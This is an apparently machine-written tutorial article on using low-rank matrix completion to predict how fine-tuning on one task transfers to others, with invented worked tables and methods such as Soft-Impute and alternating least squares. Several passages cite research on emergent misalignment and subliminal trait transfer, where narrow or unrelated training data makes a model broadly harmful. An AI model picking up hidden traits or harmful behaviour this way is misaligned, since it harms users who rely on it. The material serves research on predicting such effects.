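# Low-rank and matrix-completion models for predicting transfer between tasks

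## What a transfer matrix is and what completing it means

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. This changes how the model handles those examples, and usually how it handles other tasks too. For example, training on Italian exam questions can raise a model's score on Spanish ones, and training on bad medical advice can make a model give bad advice about money. Researchers call this effect transfer, or negative transfer when training on one task makes the model worse at another.

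The work of measuring transfer pair by pair grows quickly. With 100 possible training sets and 100 test tasks, there are 10,000 effects to measure, which takes 100 training runs with 100 tests after each. Repeating the runs or adding models multiplies these numbers. *Donors and Recipients* (Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned nine open models on each of 44 combinations of four benchmarks and eleven languages, using three random seeds per combination, and tested the results on all 44. This took 1,188 training runs.

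Low-rank models, a proposed shortcut, assume that a few hidden factors explain the whole table of effects. They estimate those factors from the measured effects and use them to fill in the rest. Filling in the blanks in a partly observed table of numbers is called matrix completion. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* that the same problem arises when a film site predicts its users' ratings and when an economist estimates what would have happened without a policy.

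In a transfer matrix, each row is a source (the task, domain or trait that a model trains on) and each column is a target on which the effect is measured. The entry in row i and column j is the change on target j caused by training on source i, with the starting model and training recipe held fixed. The order of source and target matters, since training on Italian may help Spanish more than training on Spanish helps Italian. Rows and columns can also be different kinds of thing. The matrix in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (Jin and Ren, 2024) has 85 new tasks as rows and about 140,000 passages of a model's earlier training text as columns.

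### What an entry measures

The simplest entry, used by Dymkiewicz and colleagues, is the accuracy after fine-tuning minus the accuracy before, in percentage points. This understates gains near the top of the scale. A rise from 90 to 95 gets the same entry as a rise from 50 to 55, though the first closes half of the remaining gap and the second a tenth. *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (2025) therefore divides the gain by the distance between the starting score and the highest attainable score, which gives 0.5 for the first rise and 0.1 for the second.

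Loss, the quantity that training reduces, is a finer measure than accuracy because it shifts with any change in the probability a model assigns to the correct text. Accuracy changes only when an answer flips between wrong and right. Each entry in *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) is the fall in target loss after training on the source, divided by the fall after training on the target itself. A value of 1 means that training on the source reduced the loss as much as training on the target did, and a negative value means that it raised the loss. Jin and Ren study forgetting, so their entry is the rise in loss on an old passage. For questions with a fixed answer, they instead record whether the model now gets wrong a question it used to answer correctly.

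For traits, a change in log-probability is useful. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, work on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait. They instruct a teacher to love, say, emerald, have it write lists of numbers, fine-tune a student on the lists, and then ask the student for its favorite color. The entry for teacher trait z and student answer z′ is

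average over questions of log [ probability of z′ after training ÷ probability of z′ before ]

An entry of 2.3 is a tenfold rise, whatever the starting level. If an answer's probability rises tenfold from one in a million, the student still almost never gives that answer.

The entry most relevant to safety is the rate of a behavior. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, study emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behavior that can appear after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. They combine three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), train on each of the 12 combinations and test on all 12. A second model grades every response from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and each entry is the percentage that score under 30 for alignment and over 50 for coherence.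 This entry is a level, but subtracting the starting model's rate converts it to a change.

The choice of scale affects how complicated the matrix looks. Suppose a source raises every target by the same amount in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that a behavior appears divided by the chance that it does not). An increase that takes one target from 50 percent to 70 takes another from 95 to only about 98. In raw percentages, the first target gains 20 points and the second about 3, so a model of the raw table needs an extra factor to account for a difference that comes only from the scale.

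### Rank and latent factors

The table below gives invented accuracy gains, in percentage points, for three sources and three targets. The last two columns and last two rows hold scores.

| Source | Medical exam | Law exam | Spelling test | *General score* | *Medicine-or-law score* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology quizzes | 5 | 3 | 2 | *2* | *1* |
| Case-law quizzes | 3 | 5 | 2 | *2* | *−1* |
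| Grammar drills | 2 | 2 | 1 | *1* | *0* |
| *General score* | *2* | *2* | *1* | | |
| *Medicine-or-law score* | *1* | *−1* | *0* | | |

Each gain is the sum of the products of matching scores. For biology quizzes and the medical exam, 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5; for biology quizzes and the law exam, 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3. Each of the two patterns, a score for every row multiplied by a score for every column, is a latent factor. The scores are inferred from the gains rather than measured directly, and a factor's name, such as "medicine or law", is an interpretation added afterwards.

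The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of such patterns that add up to it exactly, which here is two. Low rank makes it possible to predict the whole matrix from a few measurements. For example, a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 3 can be computed from 600 scores instead of 10,000 separate numbers. At the other extreme, if every source helped only itself, the matrix would have rank 100 and no entry would carry information about any other. The next section gives reasons to expect transfer matrices to be closer to low rank.

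Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of patterns, each multiplied by a singular value, σ, that gives its size. Each pattern's scores have unit length and are orthogonal to those of the other patterns. The table has singular values 9, 2 and 0, so its rank, the number of nonzero singular values, is 2. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers, 2022) cites the theorem that keeping the largest few patterns gives the best approximation possible with that number of patterns. Keeping only the general factor here changes the top row from 5, 3, 2 to 4, 4, 2. This low-rank approximation is close to the original but loses the difference between medicine and law.

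Suppose the 5 in the top left corner is missing. If the matrix has rank 2, the other eight entries determine that the missing value is 5. This is the simplest form of matrix completion, but a small measurement error can change the answer a lot. If the 1 in the bottom right corner were measured as 1.1, the same calculation would give 3.9. Practical methods don't solve for the missing entry exactly, and a later section explains what they do instead.

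A much plainer guess is available, and any low-rank model has to beat it. Some sources help nearly everything, and some targets improve whatever the model trains on. The additive baseline uses only these two facts:

prediction = overall level + row's offset + column's offset

The donor and recipient scores of Dymkiewicz and colleagues summarize the same two things, since they average the gains a language gives as a source and the gains it receives as a target. The best additive fit to the other eight entries in the table predicts 2.5 for the blank, half the true value, because it cannot represent the extra gain from pairing biology with medicine. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) uses a matrix whose rows are finished models and whose columns are benchmarks. Its predictor starts from the additive formula and adds a low-rank term for the residual. An additive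 matrix has rank at most 2, so a good two-factor fit does not show that any source has a special effect on any target.

### How close a matrix is to low rank

The change from 1 to 1.1 also raised the rank of the full table from 2 to 3. All measurements contain some noise, so a measured matrix nearly always has the highest exact rank its size permits. Researchers therefore report approximate measures of rank computed from the singular values.

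The share of variance explained by the top k factors is

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) ÷ (sum of all σ²)

For the first factor in the table this is 81 ÷ 85, or 95 percent. The stable rank turns the comparison around:

stable rank = (sum of all σ²) ÷ σ₁²

Here it is 85 ÷ 81, about 1.05. It lies between 1 and the true rank, and, as *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) notes, it changes continuously with the matrix where the rank jumps. A third measure uses entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread. With pᵢ as the share of factor i in the sum of all σ²,

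effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If k factors carry equal shares and the others carry nothing, this equals k. For the table it is 1.21.

The term "effective rank" has more than one definition. Roy and Vetterli used it in *The Effective Rank* for their own real-valued extension of rank, but *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) records it as another name for the stable rank. Zhao and Zhong compute the entropy version from squared singular values, as above, while Thibeault and colleagues use unsquared ones, which would give 1.61 for the same table. Effective ranks from different papers are comparable only if they were computed with the same formula.

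Subtracting averages matters even more than the choice of formula. Zeng and Papailiopoulos subtract each column's mean before they compute anything, so that a level common to all rows is not mistaken for a finding. In the invented table, this cuts the first factor's share from 95 percent to 60. When Zhao and Zhong compare their matrix with possible predictors of it, they subtract both row and column means and add back the overall mean, which removes everything the additive baseline could explain. In the invented table, the medicine-or-law factor, formerly 5 percent of the total, then makes up 90 percent of what is left.

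None of these measures is sensitive to a rare, large effect. For a 100-by-100 matrix in which every entry is 1 except for a single 20, the best rank-1 approximation explains 97 percent of the sum of squares but replaces the 20 with about 1.5. If the 20 represented an outbreak of harmful behavior in an unexpected place, the approximation would miss it despite an excellent overall fit.

### Four prediction problems

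How hard it is to predict a missing entry depends on which other entries in its row and column have been measured. In *A Comparative Study of Pairwise Learning Methods based on Kernel Ridge Regression*, Stock, Pahikkala and colleagues (2018) classify predictions about pairs of objects this way and warn that a method that is good at one kind may be poor at another. For example, a recommender that works well for new users can fail on new items.

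The easiest case is a missing cell whose row and column both contain many measurements. Ordinary matrix completion handles this case. Saha and colleagues note that classical methods assume the matrix has low rank and its cells are missing at random. Cells in a transfer matrix often aren't missing at random, because a missing training run leaves an entire row empty.

The next case is a new row with seed entries, which are a few measured effects used to predict the others. Jin and Ren fine-tune a model on a new task, check 30 old passages for forgetting, and predict it for the tens of thousands they have not checked. In the invented table, suppose a new source raises the medical exam by 6 points and the law exam by 2. The only row scores that fit are 2 on the general factor and 2 on medicine-or-law, so the spelling test should rise by 2. A matrix of rank r needs at least r seeds, and more when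 there is noise. Seeds reduce the testing needed, but the model must still be fine-tuned, at least partly, before any effects can be measured.

A new row with no entries is a cold start, and the matrix alone is nearly useless for predicting it. The low-rank assumption doesn't determine the new source's scores, because many different sets of values would keep the rank just as low. The additive baseline can only predict the column averages, which are the same for every new source. Better predictions require side information about the source, such as the text of the training set, the gradients it produces or the model's internal activations.

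The hardest case is an entry whose row and column are both new, so no one has trained on the source or measured anything on the target. The known entries then provide only their overall average, and the scores for both the row and the column have to come from side information.

Someone who is about to fine-tune a model on an unfamiliar dataset, and wants to know beforehand where a bad habit will surface, faces the cold-start row. Once the run is over, a few tests turn it into the easier problem with seeds. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, work in this easier setting with a single seed. They measure how often a model shows a trait in the domain it trained on and predict the rate in another domain from a straight line:

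Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

Φ⁻¹, the probit function, stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent much as log-odds do. The constants α and β come from earlier runs on the same pair of domains, so the new row is a new model or training setting applied to a source domain those runs covered. A source from a new domain has no fitted line yet. If the habit appears somewhere nobody tested, the matrix has no column for it, which is the hardest of the four problems.

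## Why transfer between tasks might have low rank

Matrix completion works only if a few factors account for most of a transfer matrix. The main argument for expecting low rank is based on how a single training step changes a model. Two other arguments, based on clusters of tasks and on smoothness, don't depend on training, and they make a low-rank result less informative than it looks.

### One training step

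A language model's behavior depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Call the whole list θ. The gradient of a loss is a list of the same length that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. Write gᵢ for the gradient of the source's loss and gⱼ for the gradient of the target's. One step of gradient descent on source i moves the parameters a short way against gᵢ, and the learning rate η sets how far:

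θ′ = θ − η gᵢ

Over a short distance the target's loss Lⱼ is nearly a straight line, so it changes by about its gradient times the move:

Lⱼ(θ′) − Lⱼ(θ) ≈ gⱼ · (θ′ − θ) = −η gᵢ · gⱼ

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results. Suppose a model has only two parameters, the source's gradient is (3, 1) and the learning rate is 0.01. A target with gradient (2, −1) has an inner product of 5 with the source, so its loss falls by 0.05. A target with gradient (−1, 1) has an inner product of −2, so its loss rises by 0.02. The sign of the inner product determines whether the step helps or hurts (see the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) uses the formula to trace a model's test results back to individual training examples. The derivation ignores a term that grows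 with the square of the learning rate, so the formula holds only for small steps.

Now take every pair at once. Let the rows of a matrix A be the source gradients and the rows of B the target gradients. The whole table of first-step effects is then

T ≈ −η A Bᵀ

A product of two matrices can't have a higher rank than either of them. If either the source gradients or the target gradients all lie in a k-dimensional space, T has rank at most k. In the two-parameter model, a table of a thousand tasks would have rank 2.

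Real models have billions of parameters, though, and 100 gradients can easily point in 100 independent directions. Jin and Ren connect their low-rank model to this formula and note that the number of factors then equals the number of parameters. So the derivation makes low rank possible, but it would be likely only if the gradients lay close to a low-dimensional subspace.

The formula also implies that a table with the same tasks and the same losses on both sides should be symmetric, because gᵢ · gⱼ equals gⱼ · gᵢ. Italian should help Spanish exactly as much as Spanish helps Italian. If a measured table of losses is asymmetric by more than its noise, the first step alone can't explain the transfer. Jin and Ren give a direct reason to doubt the formula as well. They found almost no correlation between gradient similarity and measured forgetting, a result discussed in a later section.

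### Whether tasks share their directions

Training on source i for many steps changes the parameters by a total of Δᵢ. If the loss on target j is close to linear over that distance, the effect on it is about gⱼ · Δᵢ. Under this approximation, the rank of the table is at most the number of dimensions that the updates span, so the table would have low rank if fine-tuning on different tasks moved the model in the same few directions.

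Much of the older evidence concerns intrinsic dimension. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) gives the definition. Start from the pretrained parameters θ₀ and allow only changes of the form

θ = θ₀ + P(z)

where z is a list of d numbers and P is a fixed rule that maps them into the full parameter space. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that reaches a chosen level of performance. *Neural Thickets* (2026) credits Aghajanyan and colleagues with the 2020 finding that fine-tuning often succeeds inside a surprisingly small random subspace. Two years before that, *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) had reported that the gradient of an image classifier lies mostly along a few directions of high curvature, about as many as there are classes in the data. In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024), training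 worked when confined to a well-chosen subspace of about 300 dimensions, and made no progress at all when confined to the "bulk" of other directions.

In a more extreme recent result, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 76 to 91 percent on grade-school math problems by training only 13 parameters. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked answers, reached only 83 percent with the same 13 parameters, so the result depends on the training method as well as the task. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also argues that the change reinforcement learning makes to a model is low-dimensional. It tests this by checking whether an adapter, a small set of added weights, can learn to copy the output probabilities of the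 reinforcement-trained model.

All of this concerns individual tasks and does not establish that the transfer matrix has low rank. If each of 100 tasks needs a single direction but no two need the same one, the matrix can still have rank 100.

The rank of the transfer matrix is different from the rank of the update that fine-tuning makes to each weight matrix in a model. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) fine-tuned a small model on instructions and found that the rank of the updates depends on how it is measured. Counting every singular value above 1 percent of the largest put the updates at 97 percent of full rank, compared with 99.6 percent for random noise. Their stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise, because a few strong directions stand out above a long tail of weak ones. The rank of the updates does not limit the rank of the transfer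 matrix. Each update is one point in parameter space and supplies one row, however simple it is, so 100 very simple updates can supply 100 independent rows.

The better evidence comes from comparing updates across tasks. *Exploring Universal Intrinsic Task Subspace via Prompt Tuning* (2021) looked for one small subspace that works for many language tasks and tested it on tasks left out of the search, which is the right kind of test. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) built a joint subspace with 8 dimensions, but from one saved model per task. A subspace built that way never has more dimensions than there are tasks, so its small size doesn't show that the tasks share anything. The tasks' positions within it also had little in common.

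In the largest study, *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) stacked 500 adapters for one language model, each trained on a different task, and found most of the variation in 16 or fewer directions per layer. They also rebuilt five image classifiers from shared directions found without using those classifiers, and average accuracy fell only from 91.3 to 87.8 percent. These results don't show that transfer between tasks has low rank, because the method compresses the weight matrices but not the list of tasks. Each model keeps its own coefficients on the shared directions, and in one experiment a new image task still required about 10,000 of them, down from 86 million parameters. With 10,000 free numbers per task, 500 tasks can still produce a transfer matrix of rank 500.

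Direct comparisons of whole updates suggest that transfer may not have low rank. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) found that updates from different tasks were close to orthogonal, though less so for tasks with similar meaning. *ACLArena* (2026) trained one model on four domains in sequence by reinforcement learning. The domains' separate contributions had pairwise cosines of at most 0.004, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means orthogonal.

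Nearly orthogonal updates can still produce a low-rank transfer matrix. Suppose 100 updates each have length 1, with a component of 0.05 along one shared direction. The remaining components are orthogonal to one another and affect none of the measured targets. Any two updates then have a cosine of 0.0025, but they all have the same effect on any given target, so the transfer matrix has rank 1. The rank depends on the part of each update that affects the targets. Neither intrinsic dimensions nor cosines between weight updates isolate that part, so finding the rank requires measuring the transfer matrix itself.

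### Clusters and smooth hidden variables

Low rank can also come from groups of similar tasks. Suppose 100 sources fall into 5 groups, and sources in the same group have exactly the same effect on every target. The table then has at most 5 different rows, so its rank is at most 5. Each group gives one factor, which is a column of ones and zeros marking the group's members, multiplied by the group's row of effects. The bound still holds if members of a group differ in strength, because their rows are then multiples of the same row.

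Even similar tasks usually don't have identical transfer, because training on one law exam, for example, tends to help that exam more than training on a different law exam does. If all 100 tasks are both sources and targets, and each gains one extra point from training on itself, the rank will normally rise from 5 to 100.

A looser condition is that effects vary smoothly. Udell and Townsend (2017), in *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?*, suppose that every row has some hidden features αᵢ, every column has hidden features βⱼ, and each entry is f(αᵢ, βⱼ) for a smooth function f. Such a matrix generally has full rank. They prove, however, that for an m-by-n matrix of this kind there is another matrix that comes within ε of every entry, as a fraction of the largest value f can take, with

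rank ≤ C · log(m + n) ÷ ε²

where C depends on f and the hidden features but not on the size of the table.

An example with one hidden feature per row and column shows why smoothness leads to low rank. Suppose each training set has an intensity α and each target has a susceptibility β, both between −1 and 1, and the table entry is e^(αβ). Its Taylor series is 1 + αβ + (αβ)²/2 + (αβ)³/6 + ⋯. Each term is a function of α times a function of β, so it counts as one latent factor. The first six terms reproduce every entry to within 0.002, whatever the size of the table. These six factors all come from the same two features, so it would be a mistake to interpret them as six separate properties of the training sets or targets.

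Udell and Townsend also conclude that "low rank structure can persist even without an underlying physical reason". A close low-rank fit is therefore weak evidence that a model contains a few distinct skills or traits. The fit could also come from a single property that varies by degree, or from clusters in the tasks the researchers happened to pick.

The theorem doesn't explain every low-rank result. With many hidden features, its proof relies on random projection, which shortens long lists of numbers while nearly preserving their inner products, and the resulting bound is useful only for enormous tables. *When big data actually are low-rank* (Budzinskiy, 2024) corrects the original claim that the bound doesn't depend on the number of hidden features. The constant C can grow very fast with that number, and Budzinskiy removes the dependence only for narrower classes of functions, including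 the plain inner product, which is the form the first-order argument gives. For vectors of length 1 and an error of 0.1, the bound on the rank is below the number of rows only when the table has at least 18,964 rows. At 100,000 rows it is still 21,713. Transfer matrices with tens or hundreds of sources are far too small for this bound to explain their low rank. If one of them is close to rank 3, a smooth dependence on one or two hidden features could be the reason.

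### What raises the rank

The straight-line approximation gets worse as training goes on. The next term in the expansion is ½ Δᵢᵀ Hⱼ Δᵢ, where Hⱼ describes how the target's loss curves. If all the updates lie in k dimensions, this term multiplies their coordinates in pairs and can add k(k + 1)/2 factors. Together with the k linear factors, the rank can reach 9 for three dimensions and 65 for ten. Later terms add more. The effective rank rose during training in the measurements of trait transfer described in a later section.

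How far the approximation holds is partly an empirical question. In *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity*, Li, Sharma and Zhang (2024) trained a starting model on all their tasks together, fine-tuned it on random subsets, and compared the real outputs with the straight-line prediction. The squared error was at most 3.5 percent of the squared output, even when the weights had moved by 10 percent. Unsquared, that is an error of about 19 percent of the output's size, and a transfer effect may be smaller than that, since it is a change in the output. The two language models they tested did better, with unsquared errors of about 6 or 7 percent. Starting from a model already trained on all the tasks also makes the test easier, since fine-tuning has less to change.

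Li and colleagues estimated how well each pair of 100 tasks would do when trained together. They projected gradients of 683,370 numbers onto 200 random dimensions, and their estimates came within a squared error of 5.7 percent. This supports the straight-line approximation in their setting, but not low rank, because 200 dimensions don't restrict the rank of a table of only 100 tasks.

Thresholds can raise the rank much more abruptly. Suppose 100 sources push toward some bad behavior with strengths 1 to 100, 100 targets resist it with strengths 1 to 100, and the behavior appears wherever the push is at least as strong as the resistance. The table of differences between push and resistance has rank 2. The table of outcomes, with 1 where the behavior appears and 0 elsewhere, is a triangle of ones and has rank 100. Its first three factors still explain 93 percent of the sum of squares, but the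 errors are concentrated along the edge of the triangle, where the behavior only just appears. Accuracy on a single question has the same problem.

Percentages raise the rank more mildly, as an earlier example suggested. In this fuller one, also invented, the sources and targets simply add up in log-odds:

| Source | Log-odds on targets A, B, C | Percentage on targets A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | −4, −2, 0 | 1.8, 11.9, 50 |
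| Medium | −2, 0, 2 | 11.9, 50, 88.1 |
| Strong | 0, 2, 4 | 50, 88.1, 98.2 |

In log-odds, the middle row is the average of the other two, so the table has rank 2. In percentages, it isn't, and the rank is 3. With more rows and columns, the log-odds table would stay at rank 2, while the percentage table could need more and more factors. Budzinskiy's proofs explain why. A curved function is a sum of powers, and multiplying a low-rank matrix by itself entry by entry produces new patterns. Undoing the curve with a logit (log-odds) or probit scale can remove the extra factors. Jin and Ren do this for questions that a model either forgets or doesn't. They add up latent factors and use a logistic curve to turn the total into a probability.

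Dividing each column by its own constant, such as the target's remaining room for improvement, doesn't change the rank. A logit scale can change it, and also has drawbacks. It is infinite at 0 and 100 percent, and it magnifies noise near both ends. For example, an increase from 1 to 2 responses in 1,000 is about as large in log-odds as an increase from 50 to 67 percent. If the effects actually add up in percentage points, converting them to log-odds will raise the rank.

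Changing the scale does not remove the rank added by isolated strong effects. A single unexpected entry can add one to the rank, and ten of them, each in its own row and column, can raise a table's rank from 3 to 13. The locations of those ten cannot be predicted from the other entries.

### A matrix that cannot be completed

The extreme case, mentioned earlier, is a matrix in which every source helps only itself. This is what the first-order formula predicts if all the gradients are orthogonal:

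| Source | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Task C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Task D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

This is the identity matrix times 10. It has rank 4, and all four singular values equal 10, so the best single factor explains only a quarter of the sum of squares. With 100 tasks it would explain 1 percent.

If the 10 for task C is hidden, only 0s remain in its row and column. Filling the gap with 0 gives a matrix of rank 3, and any other number gives rank 4, so a method that minimizes rank will predict 0. The additive baseline does even worse, predicting −3.3, because the row and column averages are both below the overall average.

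A person would immediately guess 10, because the large numbers appear where the source and target are the same task. That guess uses side information, and it works only because the row and column labels match. Suppose instead that each source triggers one unrelated behavior, so that the four tens are scattered, with one still in each row and column. The singular values are the same as before, but now the labels don't help either.

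Udell and Townsend note that their result applies even to a large enough identity matrix. By their formula, approximating every entry of an identity matrix to within 0.1 takes fewer factors than rows only when there are more than about 87,000 tasks. Even then, the theorem shows only that a good approximation exists. Finding it would require knowing where the ones are, and those are the entries that matrix completion is meant to predict.

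## How missing entries are filled in

The known entries of a table never settle a missing one by themselves, since any number could stand in the blank. Each method of completion adds an assumption about how rows and columns are related, and the choice can matter a great deal even with a single blank:

| Source | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
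| 3 | 6 | 3 | ? |

If the table has rank one, every row is a multiple of every other row. Source 3's known effects are three times those of source 1, so the missing entry is 3 × 4 = 12. They are also 1.5 times those of source 2, which gives the same value, 1.5 × 8 = 12.

The additive baseline uses differences instead of ratios, assuming that the gap between two sources is the same on every target. Source 3 is 4 points above source 1 on target A, so the blank would be 4 + 4 = 8. On target B the gap is only 2 points, so the blank would be 6. Comparing source 3 with source 2 gives 10 and 9. The least-squares additive fit to the eight known entries predicts the average of these four estimates, 8.25.

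The ratios agree exactly and the differences don't, so a rank-one model fits this table better than an additive one. With noisy measurements, neither the ratios nor the differences would agree exactly. The gap between the two predictions, 12 and 8.25, also depends partly on the scale of the entries, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. An additive model fitted to the logarithms of these entries would also predict 12, but many transfer effects are negative and have no real logarithm.

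### Penalizing the singular values

In a larger table it would be natural to look for the completion with the lowest rank. Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, point out that all known exact algorithms for this take time doubly exponential in the size of the matrix. They minimize the nuclear norm instead, which is the sum of the singular values:

minimize σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + … , with every known entry matched exactly

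The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. The nuclear norm is convex, so any local minimum a solver finds is also a global minimum.

In the small table, this method fills the blank with 5. Filling it with 12 would give the table one nonzero singular value, 17.15, while 5 gives it two, 12.95 and 2.70, which add up to 15.65. Using 5 therefore gives a smaller nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) but a higher rank. Because a large number in an unmeasured cell adds to the nuclear norm, the method tends to underestimate large effects when the known entries don't determine the missing value, which is a drawback when using it to find unexpected harm.

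Exact matching is a problem as well, because it reproduces the noise in every measurement. Mazumder, Hastie and Tibshirani (2009), in *Regularization methods for learning incomplete matrices*, consider it almost always too rigid. Their algorithm, Soft-Impute, allows some error on the known entries and minimizes

½ × (sum of squared errors on known entries) + λ × (nuclear norm)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. It repeats four steps:

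1. Fill the blanks with the current guesses, which start at 0.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of the filled table.
3. Subtract λ from every singular value, replace any negative result with 0, and rebuild the table.
4. Take new guesses for the blanks from the rebuilt table.

Mazumder and colleagues prove that the guesses converge to the minimum. In the example with λ = 1, the first round raises the blank from 0 to 0.3, and later rounds bring it to 5. Any λ below 2.7 fills the blank with the same value.

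A variant called Hard-Impute keeps the largest singular values at full size and drops the rest. If it keeps only one, successive estimates for the blank are 3.3, 5.2 and 6.5, eventually reaching 12. Its optimization problem isn't convex, so the result can depend on the starting estimates. Mazumder and colleagues suggest starting from the Soft-Impute solution.

Soft-Impute shrinks the real factors along with the noise. A penalty λ small enough to leave the real factors mostly intact may also let some noise through, so the solution can have more factors than the true matrix. Refitting the sizes of the factors afterwards, without the penalty, partly corrects this.

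### Alternating least squares

Another approach fixes the number of factors in advance and estimates the scores directly. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe the version that became standard for film ratings:

prediction = overall level + row's offset + column's offset + uᵢ · vⱼ

Here uᵢ lists row i's factor scores and vⱼ lists column j's. The method minimizes the sum of squared errors on known entries plus λ times the sum of the squared scores and offsets. The offsets account for generous users and popular films, so the product uᵢ · vⱼ only has to fit the remaining variation.

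Alternating least squares fits the row scores and column scores in turn, because finding them all at once is hard. It holds the column scores fixed and finds each row's scores with a small regression on that row's known entries. It then holds the row scores fixed and does the same for each column, repeating both steps until the predictions settle. In the small table, with one factor, no offsets, no penalty and column scores that all start at 1, the successive predictions for the missing entry are 7.7, 10.3 and 11.2, approaching 12.

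This problem isn't convex either, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who use the method for benchmark scores, average the results of several random starts. In *Matrix Completion and Low-Rank SVD via Fast Alternating Least Squares*, Hastie, Mazumder and colleagues (2014) explain that without offsets the method has the same best solution as Soft-Impute, provided the factorization allows at least as many factors as that solution needs. The number of factors therefore matters more in the example than the choice of algorithm. With the same tiny penalty, the best one-factor fit puts almost 12 in the blank, while the best two-factor fit puts 5 there.

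The prediction also depends on how the offsets are computed. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use plain averages of the known entries. In the small table, the average is 4.5 for source 3, 6 for target C and 3.75 overall, so the offsets alone predict 4.5 + 6 − 3.75 = 6.75. This is lower than the least-squares value of 8.25 because the averages for source 3 and target C leave out the blank entry, which is probably the largest in its row and column. The factors then have to make up the difference.

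Koren and colleagues also let each squared error have its own weight. In a transfer matrix, an entry averaged over ten training runs could have more weight than one from a single run.

When a row has only a few entries, the regression has little data to fit, and the penalty pulls the row's scores towards zero. When a row has no entries, its scores and offset are exactly zero, so the method uses the additive baseline.

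### Neighbors and regressions

Nearest-neighbor methods find the rows most similar to the incomplete one, usually by the distance between their known entries, and average those rows' values in the missing column, without estimating factors. Source 2 is the closest to source 3, so the prediction is 8. A plain average always stays within the range of values already in the column, so this method will underestimate the effect of a new source that is stronger than every earlier one.

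Regression on a similar column doesn't have that limit. In both complete rows, target C is twice target A, so the line through those two points predicts 12. But a line fits any two points perfectly. Zeng and Papailiopoulos skip pairs of columns that share fewer than five rows and leave the cell blank when no usable pair remains.

A regression can also use all the seed entries of a new row together. Write z for the seeds, measured in standard deviations from their columns' means. The prediction for the remaining columns is

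ẑ = R₁ (R₂ + 0.01 I)⁻¹ z

where R₂ holds the correlations among the seed columns and R₁ the correlations between the other columns and the seeds. Multiplying by the inverse keeps two nearly identical seeds from counting twice, and the 0.01 steadies the calculation. Saha and colleagues call this kernel ridge. With one seed, it predicts about the correlation times the seed. The correlations have to come from earlier rows, so they will be poor if only a few sources have entries in both columns.

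### Probabilities instead of single guesses

Each of these methods returns a single number with no estimate of its error. Probabilistic factorization models how the table was generated. *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization* (Mnih and Salakhutdinov, 2007) introduced it for sparse and unbalanced data such as film ratings. In this model, the row and column scores come from bell curves centered on zero, and each entry is the product of its row and column scores plus random noise.

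Fox (2014) notes in *Case Study 4* that the most probable scores under this model match those from penalized least squares. Using only these scores therefore gives the same predictions as that method. The penalty λ is the noise variance divided by the variance of the scores, so noisier data require more shrinkage.

The Bayesian version averages over many plausible sets of scores, each weighted by how well it explains the data. Salakhutdinov and Mnih argue in *Bayesian Probabilistic Matrix Factorization Using Markov Chain Monte Carlo* that a single best set overfits unless the penalties are tuned carefully. Averaging gave them much better predictions on Netflix's competition dataset of more than 100 million ratings. It also gives a range of predictions for each missing entry, which is wide where the row has few known entries. This range accounts for uncertainty about the scores but not for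 the possibility that the matrix isn't low-rank.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the low-rank matrix can sit behind the observations, as in Jin and Ren's model of forgotten questions:

probability of yes in cell (i, j) = f(Mᵢⱼ)

1-bit matrix completion fills in missing yes-or-no entries by modeling the probability of a yes in row i, column j as f(M_ij), where M is a low-rank matrix and f is the logistic or probit curve. Bhaskar and Javanmard (2015) tested this in *1-Bit Matrix Completion under Exact Low-Rank Constraint* on 100,000 film ratings, which they reduced to above or below average. The model predicted 72 percent of the remaining ratings correctly when trained on 95 percent of them, but only 54 percent when trained on 5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

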